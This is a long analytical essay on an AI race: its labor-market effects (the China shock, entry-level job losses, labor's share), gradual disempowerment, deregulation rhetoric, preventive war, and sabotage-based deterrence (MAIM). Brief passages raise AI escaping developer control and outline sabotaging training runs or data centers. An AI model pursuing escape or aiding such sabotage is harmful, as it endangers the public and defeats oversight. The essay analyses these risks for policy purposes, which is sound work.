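The best-measured recent precedent is the "China shock", the surge in American imports from China in the 1990s and 2000s. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labor markets that faced different amounts of Chinese competition. For each additional $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to this competition. With Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they later estimated a total loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and other businesses.

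That was less than 2 percent of American jobs, spread over 12 years, but the harm lasted much longer than most economists had expected. In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor and colleagues found that total employment in the affected places more than recovered after 2010. But the new jobs, often in low-paid services, went mostly to young adults and immigrants, and few went to former factory workers. The researchers call this adjustment generational because the places recovered largely through new people starting work there.

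The shock also changed politics. Autor and colleagues found in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020) that areas more exposed to Chinese competition became more polarized and elected more conservative Republicans.

These studies are better evidence that people adjust slowly than that the speed of the change caused the damage. They compare places that faced different levels of import competition in the same years, and nobody can observe how those places would have fared if the imports had arrived over 50 years.

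Chinese imports hit towns that depended on one or two industries, whereas the office workers most exposed to AI mostly live in cities with many kinds of employers. Companies that use AI may also grow and hire for other roles, unlike factories that closed. But a laid-off factory worker could look for work in an industry that didn't compete with China, while an accountant would have fewer other jobs to move into if AI improved at most office tasks at once.

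### White-collar jobs and young workers

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, took this estimate from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer people, rather than from layoffs.

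The 1.5 million is the gap between actual employment and an old trend, so it includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2019 and isn't a count of jobs lost to AI. Among those changes, the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

Comparisons between occupations or industries are more informative because they rule out causes that affect everyone equally. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. A Stanford study from August, which Faisal (2026) described in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, found a larger effect. Employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

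But jobs that AI can do tend to be ones that people can do from home. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whose work *McKinsey Quarterly* summarizes, attribute much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. The Budget Lab at Yale has found no clear effect of AI across the whole economy, though it considers the growing gap between younger and older graduates consistent with such an effect. AI is probably reducing the hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody knows yet by how much.

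Layoffs account for a smaller part of the disruption. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023, including about 1,200 in October 2026. American employers lay off more than 208,000 people in a typical week. The count could be too high, since some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, since others may avoid mentioning AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this count with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centers. Those jobs outnumber the layoffs, but few laid-off graphic designers can become electricians in a few months.

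The harm to people who lose their jobs may last. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that workers aged 35 and over are having the hardest time, and that finding a job takes about five weeks longer. Goldman sees a resemblance to the technological disruptions of the past 40 years.

### Workers' shrinking share of income

Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Workers' share has fallen because other income, especially corporate profits, has grown faster, so workers don't necessarily earn less than before.

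The decline began long before modern AI. By another official measure, which covers businesses outside farming, labor's share fell from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026, according to a chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It was 52.8 percent in the second quarter. In Roytburg (2026), *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains behind record profit margins largely predate the AI boom and attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment.

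The falling share is therefore weak evidence of what AI has done so far, but it matters for what comes next. Daco sees no reason for the decline to stop at 50 percent if the gains keep going to a few companies. In the 1990s, the gains from computing also went to a few companies at first, but cheap software soon spread them through the economy and wages rose. He thinks AI may not follow the same timetable.

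### Signs that change is still slow

Only about a quarter of American businesses use AI, but more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg reports. An earlier Census working paper, covering late 2025 and early 2026, found that 18 percent of firms used AI. These tended to be larger firms, so they employed 32 percent of workers. Two-thirds of these firms used AI mainly to help people with their tasks, and only 2 percent reported cutting jobs because of it, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*.

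Productivity is also growing at an ordinary rate. Output per hour rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947. Growth in the third quarter alone was much faster, at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, but single quarters vary a lot. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, the same output would need far fewer hours and the yearly figure should be higher. Larger effects in a few occupations are still possible, because they would barely show in a national average. The adoption figures are limited in a different way, because they count a firm as using AI whether it has automated a whole department or one employee asks a chatbot for help.

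Older technologies also spread slowly at first. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories didn't get half their mechanical power from electric motors until about four decades after the first power stations. To benefit fully, owners had to redesign their factories. Companies also have to reorganize to benefit from AI, but they don't need new buildings, and an AI agent that learns a new task can start doing it everywhere at once. AI may therefore spread faster than electricity did.

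Job losses could also come suddenly even if AI spreads gradually. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. If one worker in 11 were displaced evenly over a decade, that would be less than 1 percent of workers a year, well below the rate of retirement. If much of the displacement came in a single recession, millions of people would lose their jobs when other employers were least likely to hire them. This theory is convenient for people who predict disruption, because it explains why they can't yet point to much of it, and it won't be tested until the next recession.

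### Forecasts of much faster change

Amodei made one of the most dramatic predictions in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* previewed in January 2026. He expected AI to "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The prediction covers only entry-level white-collar jobs, and a job can be disrupted without disappearing. Entry-level jobs could still disappear quickly without many layoffs, because people usually leave them within a few years and employers can choose not to replace them. The 3 to 8 percent decline in entry-level postings fits this pattern but is far less than half.

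In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. They ask readers to imagine the inventions and discoveries of the past hundred years arriving within ten, while people think and institutions deliberate no faster than they do now. At that speed, the 23 years between the first atomic bomb and the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons would have shrunk to a little over two, and diplomats would have had only that long to learn what the weapons could do and negotiate an agreement.

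The claim depends on the same uncertain feedback as the intelligence explosion, and on how much progress requires slow physical experiments. A century of inventions in a decade wouldn't mean a century of change in people's jobs, because inventing something is different from putting it to use. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about jobs than about a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions on matters such as new weapons and the legal status of digital minds. A new weapon could force such a decision long before most businesses had changed how they work.

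Nobody knows how fast the change will be, so some proposals vary with its pace. In October 2025 Anthropic suggested training grants and tax incentives for keeping workers in almost any scenario, with aid for displaced workers and perhaps taxes on AI use if disruption was moderate. For fast disruption, it suggested larger changes, such as a national fund that would own stakes in AI companies on the public's behalf. These larger changes would take the longest to set up, even though a country facing fast disruption would need them soonest.

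### How disruption could weaken democracy

Rapid job losses might first damage public trust. Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, warned in Boak (2026), *AI is plowing through the workplace*, of unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy". In November she said she had "almost no confidence" that the federal government would deal with the problem (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively*). RAISE US has more than $500 million and works mainly with states and employers. Amodei suspects that much of the public hostility to data centers is really anxiety about AI's economic effects.

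Americans were uneasy about AI before most of these effects appeared. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. People often favor safety in surveys when they don't have to give anything up for it, and Gallup's question didn't cover what they would do if China pulled ahead. Even so, most of the public doesn't seem to support officials who want to remove rules to go faster.

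Workers could also lose bargaining power, even before anyone loses a job. Employees can ask for higher pay or refuse bad conditions because their employer needs someone to do the work, and employers can more easily say no if a cheap AI system can do most of it. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues that governments should therefore aim for full employment and not rely on cash payments to people without work. Payments replace income, but they don't give workers the option of leaving for a better employer. Sperling would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

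In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people have leverage when they strike, resist a tax or refuse an order. If AI does the work and provides most of the tax revenue, governments will have less reason to listen to them. People could lose their influence this way without an AI rebellion or a coup. Each step could look sensible by itself, such as replacing a slow office with a faster AI system, until people had too little influence left to reverse the process.

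Countries that depend on oil revenue give this idea some support, since many of their governments rely little on taxing their citizens and give them little say. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a publicly owned fund. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. So people don't automatically lose political power when the economy stops needing their labor.

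These examples show that good institutions can preserve people's influence, at least while most of the economy still runs on human work. No country has tested whether they could do so in a mostly automated economy. Norway also had its institutions in place before the oil money arrived, whereas a country that automated most work within a few years might have to design them while the people who needed them were losing bargaining power.

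Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition makes gradual disempowerment harder to stop. A company or army that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to one that lets faster AI systems decide, even if everyone would prefer to keep people in charge.

### China as a reason not to regulate

American politicians and lobbyists regularly use the race with China as an argument against regulating AI. Soon after returning to office in January 2025, Trump rescinded a Biden order that required AI companies to report basic safety information. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI that May, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", rather than burden developers with European-style rules. Arbel and Tokson collect many such statements, including one from the leading Senate Democrat, Chuck Schumer. He warned that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall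 behind in everything, although he wasn't arguing against a particular law.

The argument featured heavily in the 2025 campaign to bar American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The head of a technology trade group called the proposed moratorium important in the race against China, and a lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Supporters ran advertisements saying "we can't let China get the upper hand". The House of Representatives passed the moratorium as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

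Companies reasonably complain about having to follow dozens of different laws, which would be hardest for small developers. That is a reason to pass one good national law, but the moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a national one. Many state laws also have little to do with how fast anyone can build a frontier model. Rules about fake videos in elections or software that screens job applicants would hardly help China reach superintelligence first.

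Arbel and Tokson object that the race turns deregulation from an option into a necessity. Every advanced economy weighs the benefits of leading an industry such as drugs, chemicals or cars against the harm it might do, and Arbel and Tokson see no reason to exempt AI. China itself combines rapid adoption with regulation, and its government has pressed employers to slow job losses. Competition with China therefore doesn't prove that the United States has to choose between adoption and regulation.

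The race affects jobs less directly than it affects safety. American companies would automate office work to save money even if China had no AI industry, and most use whatever model is available. The race affects jobs mainly by bringing more capable models sooner and discouraging legislators from preparing for them.

### Who would pay for the adjustment

Supporters of fast development reply that growth would pay for the disruption. Amodei expects powerful AI to bring rapid growth, which should provide the tax base for measures such as wage insurance and eventually a basic income. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. The cost would be large but affordable. The US economy produces about $33 trillion a year and pays about half of it to workers. If one worker in 11 lost a job with average pay, replacing all of that pay would cost around $1.5 trillion a year,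 or 4.5 percent of the economy. If growth were three percentage points faster than usual, annual income would rise by that much extra in less than two years.

A government would still have to collect the money and hand it over. The United States could have afforded to compensate workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that government benefits replaced only a small part of the lost income in the hardest-hit places. The federal government also raises most of its revenue from income and payroll taxes, which fall heavily on wages. If more income went to the owners of AI, it would need new taxes, and the people who gained most would have the means and motive to resist them. Amodei himself fears an economy stuck with very fast growth and very high inequality.

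Another reply is that a country slowing down alone would get the disruption without the gains. If American accounting firms couldn't use the best AI, they might lose customers to foreign competitors that could, and Washington couldn't easily tax those competitors' profits. The China shock also supports this argument, since industrial growth in another country eliminated jobs in American factory towns.

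This is a good reason to let businesses keep using AI, but a weaker reason not to slow the development of new frontier models. Most American firms have barely begun to use the models that already exist, so they would still have plenty of useful AI to adopt if frontier development paused for a year or two, and workers would have longer to adjust. The delay would do more harm if it lasted long enough for foreign developers to offer much better models.

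Governments can also prepare for job losses without slowing AI development. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace of those losses doesn't justify waiting. Congress could pass wage insurance now, with payments that rise automatically if more people lose their jobs. The program would cost little if disruption stayed small, and if it came quickly, support would increase without new legislation. Wage insurance wouldn't restrict AI developers, so the race with China isn't a reason to oppose it.

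## How a race could lead to war

A race to superintelligence could start a war between two nuclear powers before either of them had built it. The main worry is a preventive attack, meaning an attack or act of sabotage intended to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. A country may launch one with no wish to conquer anybody, because it expects to be worse off if it waits. It also has many options short of a missile strike. Karl Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage, threats and the assassination of researchers in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

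### Why the country behind might attack first

Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs behind racing also give the country that is behind a reason to attack. An American official who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage will want the United States to finish first. A Chinese official who expects the same will conclude, as an American project nears completion, that China is about to lose its ability to defend itself. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, describes China's choice as permanent subordination or military action. On these assumptions, China would have to act before the project was finished, while it could still defend itself.

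An all-out war could be as bad for China as subordination, so Katzke and Futerman expect a smaller attack, such as cyberattacks or conventional missile strikes on data centers and chip factories. Chinese leaders might guess that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war over some destroyed buildings, so a non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the players who were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, since players don't face the consequences of a real war, but it shows that people in that position do consider attacking.

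By this reasoning, a country could race without much risk of war in only three cases. Its rivals might not realize that superintelligence matters, but then there would be no need to race them. The country might keep its project secret, but such a large project would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could still win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

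The United States also faces a dilemma over securing its research. If Chinese spies can steal an American project's results, China can keep up and the race gains the United States little. If they can't, China has more reason to attack.

Under this argument, a country in second place would have a motive to attack. Whether it attacked would depend on what it could get by negotiating, how sure it was about the technology, and how much it feared retaliation.

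### Why a promise of restraint might not work

The leading country could try to prevent an attack by promising not to abuse its advantage. In a 1995 article, *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon explained why such promises can fail. Because war is destructive, two countries can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But a country that is growing stronger can't guarantee that it will keep to the settlement once it is strong enough to break it. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

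Suppose two equally strong countries disagree over things worth 10 units a year for ten years, or 100 in total. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything and loses 10 to the war either way, so each can expect 40 from fighting. Sharing equally would give each 50, so they have no reason to fight.

Now suppose that one country will have superintelligence in a year, and that the other would then have only a 5 percent chance of winning a war. If the weaker country waited until then to fight over the remaining 90 units, it would win 4.5 on average and lose 10 in the fighting, so it would have to accept any terms. The leader can offer it all 10 units in the first year, but has no reason to give it anything after that. The weaker country can expect at most 10 units from peace and 40 from war now, so it attacks. Both countries would do better by continuing to share equally,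 but the leader has no way to commit to that.

A slower change would be easier to manage. If the weaker country's chance of winning fell by 5 percentage points a year, waiting out the first year would reduce its expected payoff from war from 40 units to 30.5. The leader could make up the difference out of that year's 10 units, and would need to concede less in each later year. A sudden leap in power is dangerous because the leader cannot concede enough beforehand to cover the weaker country's loss.

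The example so far leaves out nuclear weapons and any doubt about the technology. Suppose the countries share equally unless the project turns out to be decisive, in which case the weaker one gets nothing after the first year. Suppose also that a nuclear war would cost the attacker a further 200. The weaker country would then compare its options as follows:

| Chance that the project is decisive | Expected value of waiting | Attacking is better if the chance of nuclear war is below |
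|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 17.5% |
| 50% | 27.5 | 6.3% |
| 25% | 38.8 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 45.5 | Never better |

With these invented numbers, an attack makes sense only to a government that thinks the rival's project has a good chance of being decisive and that the fighting would probably stay limited. Most people who doubt that a race would cause a war reject one of those beliefs or think an attack wouldn't stop the project.

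Governments may also care about things this kind of calculation leaves out. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to a sudden leap in AI, suggests that national pride could make leaders unwilling to trade away sovereignty even when doing so would make their people safer.

### How misjudgment could start a war

Two countries could also fight because they disagreed about who was stronger. Spies and satellites can count missiles and aircraft, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count, and that even its developers measure its abilities imprecisely. If each country in the example thought it had a 70 percent chance of winning, each would expect 60 from a war, and no division of 100 could satisfy both. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its military systems.

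Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection, thinks this is a reason to move faster. In her view, the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what anyone else has. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten that period, and AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions.

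Kreps makes a good case for openness but a weaker one for speed. Her argument depends on governments being able to follow each other's progress, for instance through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She admits that a country hoping for a temporary advantage might prefer secrecy, and a race gives both countries that hope. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so the pace she calls quick might still be slower than AI companies are planning. A shorter period of uncertainty would leave less time for mistakes, but it would also make the shift in power more sudden, and that suddenness makes the commitment problem severe.

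Faster weapons could leave leaders less time to notice a mistake. Rendall and colleagues worry that a race would speed up the automation of warfare until some governments let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several countries have given assurances that they won't, but a weaker country that was losing ground might be tempted. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which partly automated the decision to retaliate, is a precedent. AI might make calmer decisions than frightened people, but it might also miss something a person would grasp at once, or fall for an enemy's trick.

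AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* suggests that a president with only minutes to decide might trust an AI system's mistaken warning, which seems more likely than a machine launching nuclear missiles itself. This could happen even if every nuclear power kept its promise to leave the final decision to a person.

Taiwan is the most obvious place for a US–China crisis. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as its own territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. Mueller adds that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry, even if the war began for reasons unrelated to AI.

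### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

For now, the United States and China each have good reason not to attack the other, because the victim could destroy some of the attacker's cities in return. AI might remove that protection by finding all of a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, so that a first strike could destroy them together, or by running a missile defense that no missile could get through.

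Fearon, whose theory explains why a sudden shift in power can cause war, doubts that AI would produce such a shift. His chapter argues that a disarming strike would require thousands of steps to go right the first time, without a full test beforehand. A simple calculation supports his argument. If a country had 100 hidden weapons and an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all would be only 37 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each one. Failures might not be independent, but a shared flaw in the plan could then leave many weapons intact.

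The defender could also respond by building decoys, disconnecting its launch systems from outside networks and choosing its moves at random, so that even a superintelligence couldn't predict them. If missile defenses became very good, the defender could instead deliver bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them into the rival's territory. Fearon therefore expects nuclear powers to stay safe from conquest even if their rivals become much richer and better armed. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous for anyone to attempt.

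Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This might be true, but a government can't plan around it. As Fearon says, anyone who assumes AI could do whatever physics permits can always imagine a threat that nobody could counter. He concedes that he would have no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. His argument is persuasive for anything short of that, and it suggests that a decisive military advantage is less likely than supporters of racing assume.

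A defender's countermeasures might not remove the risk of war, and some would be dangerous in themselves. Hiding bombs in a rival's cities would create new chances for accidents and theft, and missiles programmed to ignore later messages couldn't be called back. The defender would also need time to put countermeasures in place, which a very fast race might not allow.

Mueller argues that a government's fear of losing its ability to retaliate could provoke an attack, whether or not the fear is justified. Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the collection, warns that a country in that position could feel it had to strike first. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely. He is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

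### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would let a rival finish a project that could let the rival dominate it, or that might escape its developers' control and threaten everyone. Each would sabotage the other's project first, and knowing this, neither would rush to build superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

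The sabotage could begin with spying and escalate in steps. Hackers or bribed employees might quietly damage a model during training. If that failed, a country could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling system or power supply, then bomb the data center, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that bombing would probably be unnecessary and that protecting a project from sabotage would be very hard. Underground data centers could take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and they would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

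They don't expect the arrangement to stay stable on its own. They want each country to state which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centers far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI services. They also recommend an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centers. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses followed the same logic. It kept both superpowers vulnerable so that neither would feel safe enough to attack.

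Historical examples give only mixed support to the idea that a country would attack to stop a rival from gaining a powerful technology. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program, but it never attacked. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with preventive war, but no government adopted his proposal. The Stuxnet computer worm did damage Iran's uranium enrichment equipment, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, and it later rebuilt and expanded the program.

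Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr examined the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and others have since criticized it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that sabotage might not work because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more favorable because they think the threat of sabotage would slow both countries down instead of speeding them up. But they expect it to delay progress, not stop it permanently. They also warn that if developers learned to block cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left.

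A serious weakness of the plan is that sabotage may not stop a well-funded project unless it is severe enough to risk starting a war, and rivals may not believe a threat that would be so dangerous to carry out. Cyberattacks might still do enough damage to be useful without provoking a war, but nobody knows how much they could delay a project run by a government that expected them.

Critics also doubt that a country could tell when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying would be easy, since a single unknown flaw in iPhones or the messaging app Slack would give spies access to most AI companies. But spies can't steal knowledge that the developers don't have, and METR has already been unable to set an upper limit on the abilities of a model it tested. Secret sabotage is hard to recognize too. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which can hide sabotage, but a company might also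 mistake an ordinary failure for an attack and persuade its government to retaliate.

There is also no clear point at which a rival's AI becomes intolerable. Everyone can tell when a country has used a nuclear weapon, but AI improves from one model to the next. A country that attacked early would risk war over software that might be harmless, but waiting for proof might leave it too late to act. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats it as an open question whether China expects an American superintelligence to end its status as a great power or remove the Communist Party from office. If China doesn't expect either, it has much less reason to threaten sabotage.

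As a partial answer, Brundage suggests that countries agree on safety standards and threaten force only against serious violations. Everyone would then know more about what could provoke an attack. But countries would first have to agree on the standards and how to verify compliance, and deterrence by sabotage is attractive mainly because it seems to work without a treaty.

### Whether governments would really attack

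The most direct study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper. It examined three scenarios and judged the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. It also found that a country would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another country from getting one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, came to the same conclusions.

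The second finding is nearly the opposite of Katzke and Futerman's worry, because here the leading country is more likely to attack. If the United States built AGI first, it might be tempted to sabotage China's project before China caught up. It would then know that the technology worked, and would perhaps have better weapons to attack with. Americans who want to win the race so that China can't threaten them would need to consider what their own government might do to stay ahead.

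Even a low probability of war is worth taking seriously, because a 1 percent chance of a war that would kill 100 million people is an expected loss of a million lives. RAND's conclusion is also a judgment based on scenarios, not a measured frequency.

Governments might also hold back for other reasons. Mueller notes that China might be content to follow closely behind, expecting to copy American advances and put them to better use. In that case an attack would destroy the research it hoped to learn from. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looked harmless, and they expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But leaders who feel threatened enough may accept more danger than a calculation would justify. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the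 Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the chance of escalation at between one in three and even, higher than any figure in the table above.

Disbelief may therefore be keeping the risk of war down for now. The newsletter Import AI, discussing the RAND study, describes a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, since officials who understand how powerful AI could become may also see more reason to attack. Both people who call for a race and people who warn against one add to this danger when they tell officials that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the world. But keeping officials ignorant would keep them from preparing for a loss of control, and they would probably learn the truth eventually, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

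Governments could instead try to reduce the incentive to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without relying on winning the race or slowing it down. Rivals would gain less from sabotaging a country that could recover quickly, and a country that could withstand a rival's new weapons would have less reason to attack out of fear of them.

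Full protection would be expensive, however, because an attacker can pick whichever weak point remains. It would also conflict with the plan to use the threat of sabotage to deter a dash for superintelligence, which works only if each country's projects stay vulnerable. Making AI infrastructure harder to attack would reduce the temptation to attack it, but would also make it harder for anyone else to stop a reckless project.

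## What winning would bring and what losing would cost

Most people who want the United States to race accept that racing is dangerous but think losing would be worse, because the winner could use superintelligence to impose its will on everyone else. They would rather the winner be a democracy. Whether they are right depends on how much power a lead in AI would bring and whether anyone could safely hold it.

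### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, which could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. If progress were ten times faster, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the coalition's 20 to 30 years.

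Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator with a large enough lead in superintelligence could conquer other countries and might never lose power at home. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a coup. Robots that obeyed only the dictator would remove that risk, and AI could check every citizen for signs of disloyalty. Aschenbrenner therefore thinks the race could decide whether democracy survives the next century.

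He also thinks a comfortable lead makes safety possible. A country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its AI was under control, while a country only two months ahead would feel it had to keep going. He doubts that a treaty would hold, because the first country to break it might win everything. He therefore sees a large lead by democracies as the main, and perhaps the only, hope for safety.

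Amodei accepts much of this, even though he wants AI to slow down. In a September essay quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. Amodei expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent. Even if the projects avoided those risks, he writes, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bessent put it more strongly, also in September, saying that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

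Amodei concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. People who want more caution therefore have a reason to want a bigger lead. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that tighter controls on chips and distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, about as much extra time as Amodei wants for alignment research. But a country that used its whole lead for safety work would reach superintelligence at the same time as its rival, in the close race that Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want to avoid. To stay six months ahead, a country with an 18-month lead could slow down by only a year, and one with a three-month lead could not slow down at all.

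### How a lead in models becomes power

The coalition in the Gulf War had better weapons that its soldiers already knew how to use, whereas the American lead over China is in AI models. Bauschard objects that Amodei never explains how a lead in models would turn into military domination. An army of drones needs minerals, factories, energy and trained units, and a better model doesn't supply them. He thinks a lead matters only if it gives one side a specific ability that the other can't counter, such as breaking into the other's weapons systems. Iraq, unlike China, also had no nuclear weapons, and Fearon doubts that a country could safely attack a nuclear-armed rival even with a very large technological lead.

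Anthropic expects armed forces to benefit from new models "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communication, transport and logistics. Anthropic supports its estimate with a discussion of weapons development in Ukraine, but Ding thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* also calls a lead of a few months militarily meaningless, because armed forces take years to absorb AI.

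If this is right, the country that uses AI most widely may gain more than the one with the best model, as the think tank CNAS (2025) argued. People disagree about which country that would be. Anthropic worries that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. Ding replies that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at only half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies. Either way, racing to build better models would do little to help a country that lagged in using them.

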